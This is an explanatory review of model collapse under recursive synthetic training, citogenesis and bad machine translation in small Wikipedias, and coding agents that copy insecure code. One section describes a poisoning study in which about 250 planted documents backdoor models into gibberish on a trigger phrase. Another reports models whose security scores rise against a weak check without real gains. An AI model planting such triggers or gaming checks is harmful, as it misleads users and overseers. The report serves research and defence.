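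Statisticians can remove the bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, but this doesn't prevent collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance still eventually goes to zero. It behaves like an investment that gains or loses 50% each year with equal chance. The average return is zero, but one gain and one loss leave only 75% of the money. If the experiment were repeated many times with 100 beetles per round, the average variance would stay at its original level, but after 100 rounds the variance would have fallen below 36% of that level in about half of the repetitions.

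### Why rare cases disappear first

If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the mean stays the same, the share of beetles more than one original standard deviation (the square root of the variance) from the mean falls from 32% to about 10%. Beetles more than three original standard deviations from the mean almost vanish, falling from about one in 370 to about one in 1.4 million.

Something similar happens when the data consists of separate cases instead of lengths. Suppose one in a thousand pieces of date-handling code on the web deals correctly with century years such as 1900. A random sample of 1,000 pieces has a 37% chance of containing none of them (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A case that makes up 1% of the code has about a 0.004% chance of being missed. If a model can only reproduce what was in its sample, a case missing from one round will be missing from every later round.

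Language models are more flexible than this, because they can combine things they have learned and may work out the century rule from a description of the calendar. But software often makes a model favour its most probable answers, which can make the loss worse by removing unusual answers even if the model has learned them.

### The early experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and wikitext2, a collection of text from Wikipedia. They first trained the model on the real text. Then they used it to generate the next 64 tokens after each 64-token passage, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, used it to generate another, and continued this way for nine generations.

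The results are given as perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On real Wikipedia text, OPT-125m scored 115 before this training and 34 after training on the real data.

Shumailov and colleagues found that perplexity got worse by 20 to 28 points over the generations when they kept none of the original data. When they included a random 10% of it in every generation, they found only minor damage, although those models also trained for twice as long on each dataset.

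In one example, the researchers gave the models a passage about medieval church towers. The first model continued it with a muddled paragraph about churches, and the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models mostly wrote text that the first model would have been likely to produce, but also some that it would never have produced. Perplexity doubled when the researchers discouraged models from repeating themselves, so repetition doesn't explain the decline.

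The experiment is good evidence that the mechanism affects real language models as well as bell curves, but much weaker evidence about how fast large models would decline. OPT-125m was tiny even by 2024 standards, and the researchers generated text by searching for highly probable continuations, which probably sped up the loss of unusual text.

### Adding data instead of replacing it

Older web pages usually stay online as new AI-written pages are added, so a later model can learn from both. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared training runs in which each round's new data replaced all the old data with runs in which it was added to the old data.

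They proved a result for linear regression, a simple model that predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. The first model learns from T real examples with d inputs each, where random noise with variance σ² affects every answer. Its expected error is

E₁ = σ²d/(T − d − 1)

This model then produces T new answers, with fresh noise, for the next model to learn from. If each round's data replaces the last, the noise adds up and the error after n rounds is n × E₁. If the data accumulates, the error is

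E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, however many rounds there are, because the data from round i makes up only 1/i of the pool when it arrives. Its noise is therefore scaled by 1/i in the fitted weights and by 1/i² in the squared error.

| Round | Error if data is replaced | Error if data accumulates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 × E₁ | 1.00 × E₁ |
| 2 | 2.00 × E₁ | 1.25 × E₁ |
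| 10 | 10.00 × E₁ | 1.55 × E₁ |
| 100 | 100.00 × E₁ | 1.63 × E₁ |

The error stays surprisingly low given how little of the pool is original data in later rounds. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024), a follow-up to this result, points out that the original data makes up only 1% of the pool by round 100.

In this setup, adding synthetic data keeps the error limited, but a developer would still do better to leave it out. In round 10, the model has ten times as much data as the first model, yet its error is 55% higher. With ten times as much real data, its error would have fallen to about a tenth of the first model's.

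Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters (adjustable numbers) on short children's stories. The models got steadily worse when new synthetic stories replaced the old ones, but did as well as before or slightly better when the researchers added the new stories to the old ones. Having more data did not fully explain the advantage, because models still declined, though more slowly, when the researchers replaced the old stories with ever larger synthetic sets. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original "real" stories, so the experiment began with AI text.

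Results for images were less reassuring. When the researchers accumulated pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses and accessories seemed to disappear, as one would expect if rare features are lost first.

### Can 1% of synthetic data do harm?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) seem to contradict this in *Strong Model Collapse*. They argue that even when only 1% of the training data is synthetic, it can stop a model from improving as the dataset grows.

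They also study linear regression, but with a fixed mix of real and synthetic examples. Let p be the synthetic share and c² the average squared difference between the answers that the synthetic and real sources would give without noise. When there is much more data than there are inputs, the error is approximately

σ²d/n + p²c²

where n is now the total number of examples. The first part shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows, but the second stays the same. It arises because the fitted model ends up partway between the two sources. If 10% of the examples come from the wrong source, the model's answers are off by about 10% of the difference between the sources, and squaring that gives 1% of c².

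With 1% synthetic data, the lowest possible error is therefore c²/10,000. This counts as "strong collapse" because adding more data with the same mix cannot lower the error below this floor, but the model may still be excellent. If σ² and c² are both 1 and each example has 100 inputs, the ordinary error from limited data falls to that floor only at a million examples. With 24% synthetic data, the floor is 576 times higher, and the ordinary error falls to it at about 1,700 examples.

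Both theoretical results can be true because they answer different questions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that errors need not grow without limit over many model generations. Dohmatob and colleagues found that more data doesn't keep improving a model when part of that data is wrong. The second question may be more practical for developers who spend heavily on larger datasets.

The formula assumes that the synthetic source is always wrong in the same way, so its errors never average out. AI-written text on the web comes from many models, which have become more accurate over time. A language model may also learn to treat different kinds of page differently, whereas the regression model must fit one set of weights to everything. These differences could make the real floor much lower. But many people use the same few models, so some errors are probably shared.

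Dohmatob and colleagues also tested language models, again using GPT-2 and children's stories. Adding moderate amounts of good synthetic text slowed the improvement from more data. The researchers expected the improvement to stop eventually, but the experiment showed only a slowdown. Making the models larger did not reliably help. Among models trained only on synthetic stories, larger ones did better with smaller datasets and worse with the largest.

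### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Some of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers. Some definitions count any increase in error as collapse, while others require the error to grow without limit. Others are based on lost variety, lost rare cases, invented content or a smaller benefit from extra data.

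Because researchers define collapse differently, they can draw opposite conclusions from the same result. In an experiment on generating faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought the same graph was better evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses another definition, under which a model has collapsed if it does significantly worse than it would with the same amount of natural data. The regression model with accumulating data does much worse, so it has collapsed under this definition even though its error is limited.

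Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the popular fear that future models will become useless is unrealistic. In a simple model of separate cases, the expected number of training rounds before only one case remains is proportional to the size of the dataset times its variety. With web-sized datasets, developers could train trillions of models before that happened. Schaeffer and colleagues still expect some rare material to disappear, but they don't know how much or how quickly. Schaeffer was also the second author of the study on accumulating data, so this work does not independently confirm that study. However, the criticism of the definitions is convincing and easy to check.

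Much of the other work also finds that real data protects models, but the results differ on how much is needed. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) proves that total collapse is unavoidable in its theoretical model when training uses only synthetic data. Enough real data prevents collapse, but keeping later models very close to the first one requires the amount of synthetic data to be exponentially smaller than the amount of real data. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), which studies the kind of model behind many image generators, found that output stayed stable when 90% of each round's training data was fresh. These conditions are stricter than the regression result on accumulating data suggests, partly because staying close to the original is harder than avoiding unlimited error.

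Developers may also be unable to train on all the data that accumulates. If they train each model on a fixed-size sample of the growing pool, the original data makes up a smaller share of each new sample. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the error still seems to level off in such experiments, but they knew of no proof that it must.

### Experiments on code

A computer can run code, so AI-written code might seem safer to train on than AI-written prose. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) tested four code-writing models with 1.1 billion to 7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, each model wrote programs and then trained on 5,000 of them.

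The researchers chose the 5,000 programs in different ways. In some runs they accepted every program. In others they used outside checks, such as whether the program compiled (Python could read it without a syntax error) or whether it was long enough and not too repetitive. In a third group, they used the programs that the model itself rated highest. The table shows each model's chance of solving, in one attempt, a problem from HumanEval+, a set of small programming tasks. For each kind of check, it gives the version that scored best.

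| Model | At the start | After five rounds, no check | Outside check | Model's own check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SantaCoder | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2 | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model got much worse with every method. For Qwen2.5-Coder, requiring programs to compile raised the share of selected programs that ran successfully from 33% to 90%, yet the model still lost most of its ability. A program can compile and still give the wrong answer, as it would if it treated every year divisible by four as a leap year.

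Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs checks independent of the model. They give a good theoretical reason: if a model gives about the same rating to everything it tends to write, selecting by those ratings is the same as not selecting at all. They saw signs of this in one of the self-checks, where the model's ratings of its own code rose while the code's correctness fell.

The scores support that conclusion less clearly. Three of the four models got their best final result on HumanEval+ with their own check, but on MBPP+, another set of programming tasks, two models did best with no check. None of the outside checks tested whether a program did what the task asked. The experiment therefore shows that weak checks are not enough, but not what good ones would achieve. The models also learned from their own newly generated code in every round, which is much closer to replacing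 data than to accumulating it.

### Why checking changes the result

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, studied what happens when someone selects the synthetic data before training. In their theory, a generator labels examples as one of two types, and a share p of the labels are wrong. The checker keeps a correct example with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. With unlimited data, the next model learns the right rule if

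p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

Training works if correct examples outnumber wrong ones after the check. Without a check, the generator has to be right more than half the time. If a checker keeps 90% of correct examples and 30% of wrong ones, training works as long as the generator's error rate is below 75%. The theory assumes an idealised task with two possible answers. It predicts a perfect model below the threshold and a completely wrong one above it, which is a much sharper split than real models would show.

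An experiment with a harder task supports the general idea. Researchers trained a model on 200,000 examples to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. About 20% of its answers were correct to within 1%. They then trained new models on its answers. A model trained on ten million unchecked answers, 50 times as many examples as the first model was trained on, was worse than the first. When the researchers kept only correct answers, the new model was nearly twice as accurate as the first. Even with a check that let through about half of the wrong answers, the new model was better than the first.

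When the first model proposed 50 answers to each problem, at least one was right 60% of the time, but the one it ranked highest was right only 19% of the time. The check therefore added information that the model didn't have. Tests are useful for training on code for the same reason, since running a program can reveal a mistake that its author, human or AI, overlooked.

Choosing a good judge is harder when there is no exact test. Feng and colleagues also trained Llama-2, an open model from Meta, to summarise news stories. They then selected its summaries for further training in three ways:

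- Comparing the summaries with ones that professionals had written worked best. Training on the best eighth of the AI summaries beat training on all the human-written ones.
- Letting Llama-2 select the summaries it found most predictable also improved on the original model.
- Letting Llama-3, a newer model that wrote better summaries, select them in the same way did about as well as choosing at random.

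The best method needed a human-written summary of every story, so it could not replace people's work. The Llama-3 result shows that a model can be better at writing without being better at judging. But Llama-3 never graded the summaries for accuracy, so the result is weak evidence about modern AI reviewers that open the source and check each claim.

For shared code and Wikipedia, these results suggest that a contribution's value as training data depends more on whether someone checked it well than on whether AI wrote it. An AI-written leap-year fix that passes a test for 1900 is more useful for training than a wrong one that a person typed. A developer can run a project's tests before training on its code, even if the maintainers never ran them. It takes much more work to check whether thousands of Wikipedia references support the sentences that cite them.

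Checks can't solve every problem, because they only remove material. If no program in a dataset handles century years correctly, a test will reject them all but can't supply one that does. Strict selection may also reduce variety, for instance if it favours short and familiar solutions. Developers who rely on checked synthetic data therefore still need another source of unusual cases, such as older human-written data or problems people have recently encountered.

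### What progress in 2026 shows

The strongest models improved enormously in 2026, especially at programming and mathematics, while AI text spread quickly across the web. This is strong evidence against the prediction that having a lot of AI text on the web would soon make new models useless. By September 2026, *It's All Training* (2026) had proposed a recipe for training a language model entirely on synthetic data.

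The progress doesn't show that unchecked AI text is harmless, because nobody knows how good the same models would have been without it. Developers also used more computing power, better training methods and better filters, any of which could have hidden a moderate loss of quality. Some of the exposure is too recent to have had its full effect. In a collection of web pages finished in January 2025, only about 11% of the pages contained AI text, less than half the share in August 2026.

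Programming and mathematics are also the subjects in which developers can most easily check an answer, by running a test or a proof checker. Improvement in these subjects is consistent with the finding that checked synthetic data helps. It is much weaker evidence about subjects such as obscure beetles, local history or languages with few speakers, where a model has few human-written pages to learn from and there is no quick way to test whether a sentence is wrong.

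Average scores can hide these losses. If a question type makes up one in every thousand test questions, a model that can no longer answer it loses only a tenth of a percentage point. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) is part of recent work on forecasting which rare cases will disappear. A model can also improve on average while learning a specific false fact or an insecure coding practice, and a single bad source may be enough to cause this.

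## Can errors in the commons pass into AI models and come back?

Each step of such a loop can happen. In experiments, models have picked up flaws from the code they trained on and from code they read while working. People have also filled small Wikipedias with bad machine translations, and developers have trained many models on Wikipedia. But none of the studies described here traces a single error from the commons into a model and back, so nobody knows how often this happens.

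### One error, step by step

Suppose someone adds an AI-written sentence to Wikipedia saying that a rare beetle is nine millimetres long, when it is six, and nobody checks it. If a developer trains a model on the article, the model may learn the wrong length. This takes months, and the model's answers won't show where the number came from. A model that searches the web can read the article as soon as a user asks about the beetle, and it may give a link.

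The user then puts "nine millimetres" on a nature website. Later, a Wikipedia editor who doubts the sentence finds the website and cites it. The claim now seems to have two sources, but both go back to the same edit. If two independent sources each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1%, but if one copied the other, the chance is still 10%.

Whether the error spreads depends on how fast people copy and correct it. If each existing copy leads to r new ones in a year, and people correct a share f of the existing copies, the number of copies changes by a factor of

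1 + r − f

If 100 copies of an error lead to 20 new ones in a year (r = 0.2) and people correct 30% of the original 100 (f = 0.3), 90 copies remain. If people correct only 10%, the number rises to 110. The danger is therefore greatest where many people reuse the same text and few can correct it.

### Newspapers did it first

Errors spread from Wikipedia and returned to it long before chatbots. In 2008, an American student added an invented nickname, "Brazilian aardvark", to the English article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. British newspapers repeated the name, and the article later cited one of them as evidence. The cartoonist Randall Munroe called this process "citogenesis" in 2011.

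An editor can often expose a case like this by comparing the newspaper's date with the article's edit history. Chatbots make this check harder because their answers are usually private and differ in wording, so websites that rely on them can look independent. A false claim may also look well sourced from the start, because AI-written Wikipedia text often cites real publications that don't support it. But a model that opens several sources could break the loop if one of them describes an actual specimen.

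### Wikipedias with few fluent editors

Small-language Wikipedias are especially exposed to this cycle of errors. Machine translation is often poor in these languages, and someone who can't read the result can still publish it. There may be hardly any fluent editors to remove it, and little other text in the language for a model to learn from.

According to *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research* (2022), almost all Wikipedia datasets for training language models included every article regardless of quality. But tests built from Wikipedia often used only its best articles, so they might not reveal what a model had learned from the worst ones.

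In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024), Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues used simple filters to remove text in the wrong script and duplicate or near-duplicate articles from every Wikipedia edition except English. The filters removed about 29% of all articles but only 12% of the text, since most of these articles were short. The check for identical text alone removed almost 60% of the articles in the Yorùbá edition, many of which contained just the word for "Reference". The edition in Cebuano, a Philippine language, was written almost entirely by bots and lost 80% of its 6.1 million articles.

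The researchers then trained small models in 50 languages, with and without the filtered-out text, and tested how well the models could identify a text's topic. In most languages the two scores were within five points of each other, so the removed articles had taught the models little. The Cebuano model scored 12 points higher without them, but the model for Acehnese, an Indonesian language with only about 13,000 articles, scored 12 points lower. When the researchers started from a model already trained on many languages, filtering improved the Acehnese result by eight points. Poor text may therefore help a model that has little else to learn from.

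The 29% does not measure how many articles contain errors, because an article that a bot wrote from a template can be correct, and a unique page of nonsense in the right alphabet passes all the filters.

Bad translations also reach models from the rest of the web. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) examines the Yiddish part of mC4, a widely available collection of training text. At least 29.8% of its documents seem to be machine translations, judging by web addresses that belong to automatically translated versions of the same site. Another 21.9% are in Hebrew.

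A small Wikipedia can be a good one. Tatariya and colleagues sorted editions into four quality groups, and the best group included 113 editions in languages with very little digital text. They think this reflects dedicated moderators. Inari Sámi, a language of northern Finland, has only a few hundred speakers. About seven or eight people helped create its edition, and one of them wrote for it every day from February 2020, according to Wikimedia Norge's *From the Incubator to the world* (2020). People can also ruin an edition without AI. In 2020, readers discovered that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written thousands of articles on the Scots Wikipedia.

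### The Greenlandic edition

On 12 September 2025, the committee that oversees Wikipedia's language editions decided to close Greenlandic Wikipedia. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* reproduces its reasons. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible. People had added text from experimental translation programs and later from AI tools such as Google Translate, and the only active administrator had to keep deleting the nonsense. The committee concluded that the edition could harm the language.

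Eurac Research's *Greenland* describes a "doom loop" in which bad translations become training data and lead to more bad translations. The loop is plausible, but only parts of it have direct evidence.

| Step | Evidence in the Greenlandic case |
| --- | --- |
| People posted bad machine translations | The committee and the administrator saw them, but gave no count |
| Developers trained models on these pages | Likely, because most Wikipedia datasets included every article |
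| The pages made the models' Greenlandic worse | Inferred |
| People posted the output of those same models | People posted AI output, but nobody has traced its errors to earlier pages |

The models may have written bad Greenlandic simply because they had seen so little of it. Eurac Research notes that schools, the media and public bodies use the language, so a developer could look there for better text than Wikipedia's.

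Closing the edition stops people from adding more nonsense, but older copies remain in training collections. The committee moved the remaining articles to the Incubator, a public site where volunteers prepare new editions, so those articles may also enter future training data.

### Insecure code that models copy

The evidence is stronger for code, because researchers can test whether a program has a particular flaw. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 114 papers on training data and the quality of AI-written code. Ten of them connected vulnerable training code with insecure output. One found that GitHub's Copilot reproduced vulnerable patterns more often than the corrected versions. Another found that a training collection contained 19,944 outdated files whose later versions fixed known vulnerabilities. But few of the 114 papers changed one property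 of the training data while keeping everything else the same, so most can't show that the data caused flaws in the output.

*Quality In, Quality Out* (2025) comes much closer. The researchers scanned about 4.4 million Python functions from open-source projects and found quality problems in 5%. They trained one copy of a small code-writing model on all the functions and another on a cleaned set, then had each write more than 550,000 functions. Quality problems appeared in 5.85% of the first copy's functions and 2.16% of the second's. Cleaning did not noticeably harm correctness, since the two copies solved 51% and 50% of a separate set of programming tasks.

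Cleaning helped less with security. The paper's totals imply that security problems fell by 45%, from about 5,000 to 2,800, while problems of all kinds fell by 69%. The researchers used the same scanner to clean the data and grade the results, so the improvement may be smaller for flaws the scanner can't recognise. And some problems didn't come from copying. For example, the model often wrote pointless "if" statements, which were rare in the training code.

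A model can also copy a flaw without having trained on it. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave coding agents the same task in two versions of a repository, one where similar existing code was secure and one where it was not. To make the insecure version, the researchers might remove a check that stops a program from reading past the end of its memory. They then attacked the agents' code to see whether it had the same weakness.

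Every agent wrote less secure code when the existing code was insecure. In 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, the average gap in secure results was 35.4%. The agents tested included recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The effect was much smaller in 96 tasks that involved writing a separate web application, where insecure neighbouring applications reduced the share of correct and secure results by an average of 3.4% compared with having no neighbours.

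When the researchers asked the agents to review their own insecure code, the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. Warning them beforehand about existing code reduced the copying but didn't stop it. Telling them to follow the project's style made it worse, which is awkward for maintainers, who normally want contributors to do that.

The C and C++ tasks all came from places with known vulnerabilities, so the 35.4% gap doesn't apply to everyday programming. *SoK* (2025) reports a different result from an earlier experiment, in which models that saw the repaired version of a vulnerable function reproduced the flaw about as often as models that saw the vulnerable one. The results might differ because the earlier experiment used older models, or because it put examples directly in the prompt instead of letting an agent explore a repository. Sun and colleagues' experiment better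 reflects how people now use agents.

### Do newer training methods help?

Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, tested 32 models from seven families on 119 programming tasks. In every family, the newest models wrote more code that both worked and passed security tests than the oldest did, but every family still produced some code that worked but was insecure. Most models left programs open to log injection, which lets an attacker forge entries in a program's records. The newest Google and OpenAI models were also worse than earlier versions at avoiding some memory and number-handling errors.

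Extra training aimed at security can reduce these weaknesses:

- *SecPI* (2026) trained models on about 1,300 examples of reasoning about security. The share of code that was both working and secure rose by an average of 9.3% on one set of tests, but by only 2.3% on another that asked for whole web applications.
- In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026), extra training cut the total severity of weaknesses by about 60% to more than 80%, depending on the model and programming language. Missing checks on users' input remained common, and the training occasionally introduced new ones.

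*SecureForge* (2026) found that leading models produced vulnerable code more than 13% of the time even when researchers told them to write securely and gave them the guidelines. Automatically improving the instructions lowered that rate by up to 48%.

*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) found that when a model is trained against a poor security check, its reported security can improve without a matching improvement on separate tests. Feedback from an attack that the researchers could rerun worked better. Maintainers prefer bug reports with a reproducer for much the same reason.

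### A few hundred planted documents

An attacker may put harmful material into the commons on purpose. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how much of this material it takes to affect a model. The researchers, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and tried to make each one write gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase.

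About 250 planted documents were enough at every model size, but 100 were not. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, and the planted documents made up 0.00016% of its data. Earlier researchers had assumed an attacker needed a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which for the largest model would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length. A huge training set therefore offers much less protection than people had thought.

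The experiment does not show that 250 false articles would make a leading model believe something untrue. Even the largest model tested was small by current standards, and the behaviours were narrow. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the effect would survive the later training that makes a model a helpful and safe assistant. In a related experiment, where the phrase made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

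Ordinary errors also face more competition from correct text. The phrase in the experiment presumably appeared almost nowhere else, so the model learned no other response to it from the clean text. A web page claiming that 1900 was a leap year competes with many correct ones, but a page with the wrong length for a rare beetle may be the only one that gives a length. A few bad documents, whether planted or simply mistaken, can therefore probably affect a model most easily on obscure subjects and in small languages.

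### Which defences work for which errors?

| Defence | Works best for | Misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering by pattern | Text in the wrong language, familiar insecure code | Plausible false claims |
| Removing duplicates | Bot templates, claims copied word for word | Reworded copies and the one copy that remains |
| Preferring older text | Errors that AI introduced | Older human errors, outdated code |
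| Preferring well-reviewed text | Mistakes that a careful reader would notice | Subjects and languages with few reviewers |
| Running tests | Code that gives wrong answers or fails to stop a known attack | Flaws that nobody has written a test for, and most prose |
| Correcting the source | Any error that someone has found | Existing copies and models already trained on them |

Filtering takes little enough computation to use on whole collections. For some small languages, more than 90% of the documents that software had assigned to the language were in a larger, related one. *FineWeb2* (2025), which presents a multilingual collection of web text for training models, describes removing the misclassified documents with lists of words that are common in one language and rare in others. Scanners for insecure code are also useful. He and colleagues cite one whose warnings were right 96% of the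 time, but it missed 21% of the insecure patterns it was meant to find.

People can catch more, but they are far too slow to check everything. In one audit that He and colleagues describe, reviewers spent about 108 hours on 333 code samples, or about 20 minutes each. At that rate, checking the 4.4 million Python functions in the cleaning experiment would take over 1.4 million hours. Careful checking makes more sense for a small, valuable dataset. In another study that He and colleagues reviewed, models trained on hand-checked security fixes did better than models trained on an unchecked set about 19 times as large. *Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) gives similar advice for Luxembourgish, though the first Acehnese result shows the risk of discarding too much.

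Preferring older text works better for prose than for code. A copy of Wikipedia from 2021 contains hardly any chatbot text, even if it repeats a few invented nicknames. An old copy of a repository may contain vulnerabilities that its maintainers have since fixed, as the 19,944 outdated files in that training collection did. Developers should generally train on the latest version of a file, after scanning and testing it. Ordinary tests won't find most security flaws, because vulnerable code can work normally until someone attacks it.

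Correcting the source can't change what a model has already learned, but it can help a model that reads the source while working. If an editor corrects the beetle's length, a chatbot that opens the article can give the right answer straight away. Fixing code may help even more, because agents in Sun and colleagues' web application tasks wrote more secure code with secure examples nearby than without them. A maintainer who repairs a vulnerability may also prevent the next agent from copying it. But someone must first recognise the error, and the Greenlandic Wikipedia had hardly anyone who could.
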